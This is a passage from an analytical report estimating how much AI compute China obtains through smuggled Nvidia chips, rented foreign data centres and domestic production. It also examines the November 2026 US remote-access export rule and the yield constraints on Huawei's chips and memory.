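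Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman near Houston, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The authorities stopped about $100 million worth before it left the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China. At $35,000 each, they would cost about $62 million, less than half of the $160 million total.

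Prosecutors in Singapore have also charged five people and six companies over purchases of servers, including 917 from a company called Aperia. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so the charges are for offenses such as defrauding the supplier, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the chips reached China. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 out of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China.

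### Resale inside China

Reporters have had little trouble finding sellers of restricted chips in China. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors selling them online and spoke to 25. A month later the New York Times counted nearly 100 shops selling them. One seller told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

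The biggest sales were in the spring and early summer of 2025, while the American government was blocking the H20. The Financial Times found that sellers sold over $1 billion worth of restricted chips in about three months. Epoch AI estimates that this was roughly 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for nearly $400 million. Many of the chips came in ready-built racks, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, so buyers didn't have to assemble servers from parts. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had no evidence of diversion.

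Smuggled chips cost more than the manufacturer charges, between 1.3 and 2 times as much in the deals for which Epoch AI has both prices. A broker who calls himself William arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. The order was so big that Nvidia staff came to check the installation.

Adding the chips in the reporting on sellers to those in the diversion cases could count some chips twice. Supermicro servers were popular on the Chinese black market in 2025, and some may be the ones in the New York indictment.

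### How Epoch AI gets to 660,000

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's compute. It gives a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch used two models, one for each stage of the trade, and ran each many times with random values for the uncertain inputs to get a range of results.

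The diversion model starts from the known cases:

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | One defendant has pleaded guilty, one not guilty, one is at large |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Under investigation, no charges announced |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Charged in Singapore |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | Charged in Singapore |
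| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Admitted |
| Seven smaller cases | about 11,000 | about 11,000 | Prosecutions and press reports |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 per cent of the total, partly because many of their chips were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

The model counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers as having reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then subtracts about another 20 per cent for exaggerated or false reports, and divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all diverted compute that has been discovered.

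A rough version of this fits on the back of an envelope. Three-quarters of the Supermicro compute is 106,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's is 55,000, and the other cases add 30,000. That makes 191,000, or 153,000 after the 20 per cent discount. The rest depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Calculation | Smuggled H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 153,000 ÷ 0.10 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 153,000 ÷ 0.25 | 612,000 |
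| 50% | 153,000 ÷ 0.50 | 306,000 |
| 80% | 153,000 ÷ 0.80 | 191,000 |

The full model gives a median of about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the back-of-the-envelope calculation covers nearly all of that range. Epoch AI assumes that the rate is most likely about 25 per cent and probably between 10 and 80 per cent, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60 per cent, which would raise the calculation's lowest figure to 255,000.

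There is little evidence for the 25 per cent figure. Epoch AI bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, about 33 per cent. It reasons that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender also learns about the earlier shipments. That seems sensible, and it fits the Earthmade case, in which one indictment revealed two years of alleged shipments. But tax authorities can estimate undetected evasion by auditing a random sample of people, and nobody has done a similar audit of Malaysian server purchases.

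A 25 per cent detection rate also means that for every H100e detected, three more go undetected. That's easier to believe of small dealers than of schemes as big as Supermicro's, because a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers and has nowhere to put them is fairly conspicuous. If investigators catch big schemes more often than small ones, multiplying the two biggest cases by four gives too high a total. The back-of-the-envelope estimate at 25 per cent also falls to about 430,000 if all 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips turn out to be in Malaysia, and rises to about 790,000 if they all went to China.

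The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. It therefore does not depend on a detection rate. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Values near the middle of these ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. If 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through such sellers, the total is about 146,000.

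The low ends of both input ranges together give fewer than 8,000 chips for the year, and the high ends give 1.8 million. The full model has a narrower spread because sellers are unlikely to be all tiny or all huge. For 2024 and 2025 together, it gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging random results from both, giving more weight to the diversion model, for which court papers supply specific quantities. The bottom of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either model's own range, because when one model produces a very low number, the other usually produces a higher one. That would justify more confidence if the two models' errors were independent, but the models use some of the same cases, so a cautious reader should probably treat 200,000 as possible. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that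 the total is above 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with a diversion model that allows 180,000.

### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from that figure and projected the trade through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips to H100e the same way Epoch AI does, so their results are easy to compare. The chip total in the table's middle column is Epoch AI's sum of CNAS's estimate for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025.

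| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range for H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

(The medians for single years don't add up exactly to the median for both.)

Epoch AI's total is 47 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23 per cent higher in chips. The rest of the difference in H100e comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, whereas ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting both support a large share of Blackwells, so Epoch AI's assumption is probably the better one.

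The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk built its estimate on CNAS's, and Epoch AI took most of its ranges for the number of sellers and their sales from CNAS too. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips an ordinary dealer sells, the other two estimates contain part of the same error.

### Malaysia's missing exports

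Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a different sort of test, from September 2026, which doesn't depend on smugglers being caught. It compares China's recorded imports from Malaysia with Malaysia's recorded exports to China, which in principle should roughly match. For servers in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Smuggling would produce this pattern, because a smuggler has a strong reason to hide the destination from the Malaysian authorities but much less reason to deceive Chinese customs, which doesn't enforce the American rules. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. That is well below Epoch AI's median estimate, but Malaysia is only one of the smuggling routes.

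Such a gap can have other causes. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January, but these effects are far too small to explain a sixfold difference. A bigger problem is that customs offices usually record imports by the country where the goods were made. China can therefore record a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's exports at all. The category "servers" also includes many machines without restricted chips.

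The country-of-origin rule also weakens the smuggling explanation. China should record a server assembled in Taiwan or California that only passed through Malaysia as Taiwanese or American, unless the importer declared otherwise. So the gap is decent supporting evidence, but it would be stronger if someone showed that ordinary electronics don't have a similar gap.

Malaysia's own imports are even weaker evidence of smuggling to China. The country imported about $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025). Some of those may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also filling its new data centres.

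### What a lab can do with smuggled chips

A smuggled H100 does arithmetic as fast as any other H100, but labs run into difficulty when they want thousands of them to work together. Most of the sales that reporters found were for a few hundred chips, or at most a few thousand. Assuming the same 40 per cent utilisation, William's 2,400 H100s would need about 58 days for the training run of 4.8e24 FLOP from the first section, which is slow but possible. The same run would take two weeks on 10,000 chips and about three days on 50,000.

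Quartz reported that some Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts. Even if they obtained all of the chips, which is doubtful, each site would average only about 3,200.

Nvidia provides no service or support for smuggled systems, and calls smuggling a losing proposition "legally, economically and technically", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, because it wants to show that the controls work without further restrictions on its sales. But the technical claim is plausible for big training runs. One broken part can hold up thousands of chips, and the owner has to find a replacement on the black market. A100s, H100s and Blackwells bought from different dealers are also awkward to combine, because the faster chips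 have to wait for the slower ones.

None of this matters much for work that a lab can split up. Separate batches of chips can serve users, run small experiments and generate answers for reinforcement learning, and a single rack of 72 Blackwells has enough memory for a very large model. A lab can therefore use smuggled chips for much of its everyday work and free its legal chips for the final training run.

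Epoch AI notes that its median estimate of smuggled compute is about what Elon Musk's AI company had at the end of 2025. But that company controlled all of its compute, while the smuggled chips belong to an unknown number of owners, who may include government bodies and firms that don't develop AI. Until November 2026, a Chinese lab that wanted tens of thousands of new Nvidia chips in one place could more easily rent them abroad. According to the Wall Street Journal, Alibaba did this legally in Malaysia, with Megaspeed as its supplier.

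## Renting chips in data centres outside China

Renting Nvidia chips abroad seemed legal because US export rules apply to goods, software and technology sent to another country, and a rented chip stays in its data centre. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity falls outside the rules because the seller doesn't ship anything to the user.

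### Why companies could rent what they couldn't buy

In 2023 BIS stopped Chinese companies from using foreign subsidiaries, such as ones in Singapore, to get around its chip controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force since 17 November 2023, required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips were for an entity headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or for one whose ultimate parent company was headquartered there.

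The rule didn't specify whether a chip in a Malaysian company's data centre is "for" the Chinese lab that rents it. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), an American legal publication, it appeared to companies that Chinese firms could rent time on the best chips outside China, even though they could not buy them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the world's largest importers of AI chips.

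The US government had several chances to forbid Chinese companies from renting chips abroad and didn't take them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS told suppliers to treat a rental data centre that trains models for Chinese companies as a "red flag" for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag doesn't ban the deal, but the supplier has to look into it before going ahead.

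The House of Representatives also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but it has not become law. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not cover such access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). BIS had lobbied for the bill, which suggests that the agency did not think it already had the power to restrict remote access.

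BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still required a licence, wherever the subsidiary was. Exporters had asked about this because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement into a part of the regulations that BIS was no longer enforcing. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement also covered servers containing the chips. The May guidance let data centres that already had chips keep using them, and did not address renting.

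A Malaysian company could therefore still buy chips and rent all of them to Alibaba, even though Alibaba's own subsidiary in Malaysia would need a licence to buy the same chips.

### How the arrangement worked

For example, a company in Malaysia might order servers from a manufacturer, install them in a data centre and rent a block of them to a Chinese lab. The lab's engineers log in from Beijing, copy their training data across, run their jobs as they would on local machines, and then download the finished model. GLM-5, the Z.ai model from the first section, fills about 1.5 terabytes, which takes 20 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

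Distance hardly matters for training, because most of the data moves between chips in the same building. Unlike most buyers of smuggled chips, a lab that rents can get a large cluster in one place, with the manufacturer's support. King (2026) points out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that the rules set no limit on how many chips, including Blackwells, one customer could rent.

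Renting computing power to Chinese companies was safer for a data centre's owner than smuggling chips to them, though the two businesses could overlap. American investigators are trying to trace missing chips from Megaspeed, which also rented computing power to Chinese companies.

Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told the US government broadcaster VOA (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centres more than other Chinese developers, which train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), quotes a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations as saying that the company rents the computing power it trains on and looks abroad first.

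The same report mentions a deal, first reported by The Information, that gives some idea of the size of these contracts. Moonshot agreed to pay $150 million for access to Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, but has since dropped the plan. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour that Denain and Wu assume, $150 million would buy 50 to 100 million hours, enough to run 5,700 to 11,400 H100s for a year. If the contract was for three years, it would cover a third as many chips. Either would be a large training cluster, much bigger than most of the orders reporters found on the Chinese black market.

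### How much Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. King isn't aware of any that report it to the US government either, so the estimates rely on press reports and on what is left after subtracting other customers' share.

| Estimate | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | 670,000 | Rentals that journalists have reported |
| ChinaTalk | about 1 million | Simulation with uncertain inputs |
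| Institute for Progress | about 1 million at the end of 2026, 2.8 million a year later | Projection |
| King, upper bound | about 9 million | All chips that Chinese companies could conceivably rent |

King's upper bound starts with Epoch AI's count of AI chips sold between 2022 and the end of 2025, which is 20 million H100e. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds, leaving about 16 million. American AI labs use about 5 million of these, which leaves 11 million. King lowers this to 9 million after going through the rest of Nvidia's customers.

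King thinks the true number is probably around 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. Chinese companies would reach 9 million only if they rented every available chip in the world. The 9 million figure mainly shows that a shortage of chips to rent was not what held them back.

The lower bound is also the best guess, which is odd because journalists surely haven't found every contract. But reported contracts can also include chips that nobody has installed yet. King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" a sizable amount in Malaysia. Missing contracts make the estimate too low and uninstalled chips make it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

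ChinaTalk's figure of about 1 million H100e would, by King's account, add at least 80 per cent to Chinese companies' domestic compute. The Institute for Progress projects about the same for the end of 2026. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though analysts in this small field read the same press reports. A reasonable guess for 2026 seems to be 600,000 to 1.2 million H100e, which is about equal to or more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The growth to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 now depends on how many licences BIS grants.

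### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access in mid-November and put it into force on the 19th. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had briefly resigned as chief executive of Nvidia amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. BIS (2026) describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. The rule is "interim final", meaning it applies immediately but the public can comment until January 2027.

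**The threshold.** A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The location of the parent company's headquarters decides whether a customer counts as Chinese, as it did in 2023, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so the limit in H100s is

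12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.

That is 95 ordinary eight-chip servers. The National Law Review calculates that four racks, each with 72 of the newer B300 chips, would exceed the limit. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a customer more than twice the limit each year without a licence.

A lab can run plenty of experiments on 758 H100s. But at 40 per cent utilisation, the example training run of 4.8e24 FLOP from the first section would take about six months on them, compared with two weeks on 10,000 H100s.

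Lawyers describe the threshold slightly differently. WilmerHale counts the total computing power a data centre provides to all Chinese companies, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power for "a" restricted company. If Katten's wording is right, ten Chinese labs could each rent 750 H100s in the same data centre.

**Linked data centres.** BIS counts sites that share resources or workloads as a single pool, even if only a network connects them, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster among several buildings.

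BIS also wants suppliers to consider who benefits from their customers' work. Under the rule's introduction, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips can count as "for" a Chinese company if a customer from another country uses them to train models for that company, or supplies it with models. A Singaporean start-up that rents 5,000 chips to build a model for Tencent would therefore not avoid the rule.

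BIS expects a supplier to get evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether any of them is directly or indirectly under Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the matter before shipping. This is much stricter than the May 2025 warning, because a supplier can no longer protect itself by not asking.

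**Chips already installed.** BIS treats a change to a forbidden use as a "transfer" of the chips, even if they don't move. So a Malaysian company that bought its servers in 2025 needs a licence to start renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese lab today. American cloud companies' data centres abroad are not exempt, according to WilmerHale.

The rule exempts chips used only for recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content for users, as in shopping and video apps. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and a system that generates anything new doesn't qualify. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, because it gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

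Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

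Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS confirmed the deadline of 17 February 2027 in guidance on 1 December, according to VOA. It will consider these applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial for most direct sales to Chinese companies, but nobody outside the government knows yet how many it will approve.

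In the rule's introduction, BIS now also maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. On its reading, a chip was always "for" a Chinese company if that company was the data centre's only remote user or used more than half of its computing power. BIS advises suppliers who broke the requirement to report themselves.

This older control and the new one apply to different cases. A Chinese lab that rents 5,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a large data centre is far over the new threshold, but the older control doesn't apply because the lab uses only 5 per cent of the capacity. A lab that rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre is under the new threshold but over the older control's 50 per cent limit.

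BIS's claim that this was always the law is hard to believe, because its May 2026 guidance on the same requirement referred to exporting chips *to* companies with Chinese headquarters and did not mention a 50 per cent test. But Nvidia appears to have taken the test seriously. Shortly before the rule came out, it told data centre operators that 51 per cent of their business had to come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

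WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has legal authority for everything in the rule, since Congress has not passed the bill that would have settled the matter. The weakest part is probably the requirement that a foreign company get a licence to provide a service on chips it already owns. A condition on new chip shipments looks safer, because BIS's job is to regulate exports of goods. If a court struck down only the licence requirement for services, Chinese labs could keep renting their current clusters but would have trouble finding newer ones.

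### First effects on the labs

The most specific report about a lab concerns Moonshot, which has been releasing a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to the person quoted by Reuters, the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and chips available in China could not make up the difference. Kimi K4 might then arrive around mid-2027 instead of in January 2027.

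This is one unnamed person's account of an internal forecast, and it describes the worst case. Moonshot could keep some of its foreign compute, since it can still rent small clusters and its suppliers can apply for licences. The forecast still gives a rough indication of how much the company depends on renting. If the time between releases depended only on computing power, a doubling of that time would mean that about half of Moonshot's development compute is abroad. The real relationship is looser, because research also takes time and a lab can choose to train a smaller model.

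Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Two people told Reuters it was behind schedule, and one of them attributed this partly to American labs' efforts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The rule came into force only on 19 November and gives existing arrangements until February, so it can hardly explain why the model wasn't ready that month. But the person who mentioned distillation thinks the rule could delay the release further, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

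Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese labs will increasingly have to rely on domestic chips, according to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. This is on the record and better sourced than the reports about Moonshot and Z.ai, but it is much vaguer, and neither company put a figure on the loss. Alibaba designs its own chips, so it stands to gain if labs rely more on domestic ones.

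Other people quoted in the report disagree about how far the damage will spread. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said the rule and the measures against distillation together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education company, said firms that build applications had noticed very little, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need the best chips.

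The supply of new chips may shrink faster than the rule requires. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. If that continues, data centres there won't be able to expand for Chinese or other customers.

### Ways around the rule

A Chinese company could stay below the threshold by renting many small clusters from unconnected operators. To keep 670,000 H100e, Chinese companies would need nearly 900 separate sites, assuming that the limit applies to all Chinese customers of a site together. Renting that many isn't practical, but a single lab could manage five or ten. It could use them for experiments or for serving users outside China, since neither requires the sites to work together. Joining them up for a large training run would be slow, and would probably make them "linked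 data centres" as well. The rule is therefore likely to hurt large training runs more than serving. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, similarly told VOA that the limits would have a major impact on the big initial training runs for flagship models.

According to the National Law Review, the new rule doesn't cover chips in American data centres because they have never been exported. A Chinese lab could in principle rent 10,000 chips in Virginia. But few labs are likely to base their plans for the next two years on renting there, because American authorities can inspect or switch off the machines training their best models, and Congress is angry about Chinese access to chips.

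Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe. European data centres can still import chips without the new country licence, so there should be more new hardware there than in Malaysia. But the rental threshold applies worldwide, so a European operator, like a Malaysian one, needs a licence to rent Moonshot more than 758 H100s. Europe therefore helps only if BIS is more willing to approve applications from there, or if the operator doesn't know who its customer is.

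Hiding the customer may be the most promising method for a company willing to break the rule. A lab could rent through a firm in a third country that has no visible Chinese owners. BIS asks about indirect control to catch this, but the checks rely on what the data centre tells its supplier. An operator that wants more Nvidia chips next year has a good reason to be honest, but that reason weakens once it has all the chips it needs, and BIS has few inspectors. BIS's main threat is against governments. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the consequences that BIS may consider for countries that tolerate evasion.

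The exemption for recommender systems may also indirectly help Chinese companies develop models. ByteDance and Alibaba need a lot of computing power to choose videos and products for their users. The exemption lets them run some of that work on rented chips abroad, without deceiving BIS, which would free chips in China for model development. The gain depends on how many of their chips in China do this work now and are also good enough for training.

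### Whether the rule speeds up Chinese self-reliance

Huang's argument that controls push Chinese labs towards Chinese chips also applies to renting. Zhang Yi, the founder of the research firm iiMedia, told AFP that the new rule could speed up the shift to Chinese chips, and he expects the shift to become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks China's AI industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

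Renting Nvidia chips abroad had weakened Chinese labs' incentive to switch to domestic ones, and Huang is probably right on this point. Moving a training system from Nvidia to Huawei chips takes months of engineering, and a lab that could get Blackwells in Malaysia had little reason to do that work, even if officials in Beijing wanted it to. Moonshot, for example, relied on foreign data centres. Reuters' sources say it only now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

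China's chip factories were already almost full before the rule, so extra demand won't increase the number of chips they make in 2027. The rule could still improve the software, because more labs will be finding and fixing the faults that make long training runs fail on Chinese hardware. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether that hardware can sustain such runs at a level close to that of the leading Western labs.

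## Chips made in China

Chips made in China are the only source of computing power that the United States can't cut off by refusing chip licences or restricting foreign data centres. It instead restricts access to the machines, memory and foreign factories that chipmakers need. These controls matter most for Huawei, whose Ascend chips provide about 80 per cent of the AI computing power that China produces, according to Epoch AI.

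### Design and fabrication

Huawei designs its own Ascend chips, and the export controls do little to prevent that. But US rules bar Chinese firms from using foreign factories to make advanced AI chips, so Huawei can't legally have the Ascend made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

Huawei got around this rule for a while by buying about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary called Sophgo. Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make chips, and each is cut into pieces called dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number of Ascend dies from TSMC at more than 2.9 million. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, contains two dies, so this stock was enough for at most about 1.45 million of them. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected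 the stock to run out within nine months.

After that, Huawei depends on SMIC's factories in China. Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print very fine lines in one exposure, but export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC uses older ones and exposes the same layer several times, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production is in the 7-nanometre class and fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with three months at TSMC for similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

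The controls on equipment have had gaps. SemiAnalysis noted that China could still buy a Dutch machine that can be used to make 7-nanometre-class chips, and that Japan and the Netherlands often adopted American restrictions months late or not at all. Chinese companies used the delays to stockpile tools.

SMIC also has to throw away many of the dies it makes. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. By the same formula, 18 per cent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get about 50 working dies per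 wafer for the 950 but only 14 for the 910C.

That is probably why Huawei made its new chip smaller, even though it is slower than the old one. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, former US official Chris McGuire suggests a deeper problem: TSMC may have made nearly all of the earlier Ascend dies, and SMIC few or none.

SemiAnalysis is much more optimistic about SMIC. It forecast that SMIC could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called that forecast conservative. If SMIC used all that capacity for Ascends, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. But Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies it started from about 20,000, less than half of what SemiAnalysis estimated for the end of 2025.

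SemiAnalysis may be right that fabrication isn't the tightest limit, even if its numbers are wrong. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, they would take about 43,000 wafers, or roughly two months of SMIC's output at the lower figure. SMIC has other customers, but it could move capacity from phone chips to AI chips if Huawei had enough memory for them.

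### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to produce because thousands of tiny vertical wires run through each stack. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world market. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced controls on HBM sales to China and required full compliance by the end of the month.

Samsung used the interval to ship 7 million stacks to China, according to SemiAnalysis. With earlier deliveries and those from other suppliers, China's total reached 13 million. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Huawei used much of the stock in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026.

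Some HBM also arrived through smuggling. SemiAnalysis reported that two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, sent it to China attached to chips that didn't work. Epoch AI estimates the quantity from unusual jumps in the two companies' revenue, but calls the estimate highly speculative.

CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, makes plenty of ordinary computer memory but has only recently started making HBM. According to the Hindustan Times, only a fifth of its HBM3, a type that Korean companies began shipping in 2022, is usable. A Russian article, *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), cites the Korean outlet Chosun as reporting that 25 to 30 per cent of CXMT's eight-layer stacks work at first and about 70 per cent of those pass the final tests, which leaves 18 to 21 per cent usable.

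Stacking lowers yields because one bad layer or connection ruins the whole stack. If each of eight layers has an 85 per cent chance of being good, 27 per cent of the stacks will work. For 70 per cent to work, which is roughly SK Hynix's yield on the newer HBM3E, each layer needs a 96 per cent chance. CXMT also plans to start limited production of HBM3E, with a yield of 20 to 30 per cent, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

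CXMT can't switch its ordinary production lines to HBM without extra equipment to make the vertical connections and stack the dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that it was starting only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and projects 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the US to relax its controls on HBM but didn't ask it to relax those on lithography or access to TSMC, which also suggests that memory is the bottleneck.

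Huawei responded by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950DT has HBM, while the 950PR has slower memory. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the cheap memory in phones and laptops, partly because a purported picture of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 with the earlier worked example, a model with 40 billion active parameters. The last row assumes 40 per cent utilisation, which Chinese chips may well not reach.

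| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated production, 2026 | 430,000 | 750,000 | 320,000 |
| H100e per chip | about 0.8 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Source of memory | Stockpiled foreign HBM | Chinese, probably not HBM | Chinese HBM for 240,000 chips, smuggled for 80,000 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 3,200 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Time to fetch the parameters for one token | 25 ms | 50 ms | 20 ms |
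| Training run of 4.8e24 FLOP on 10,000 chips | 18 days | 28 days | 28 days |

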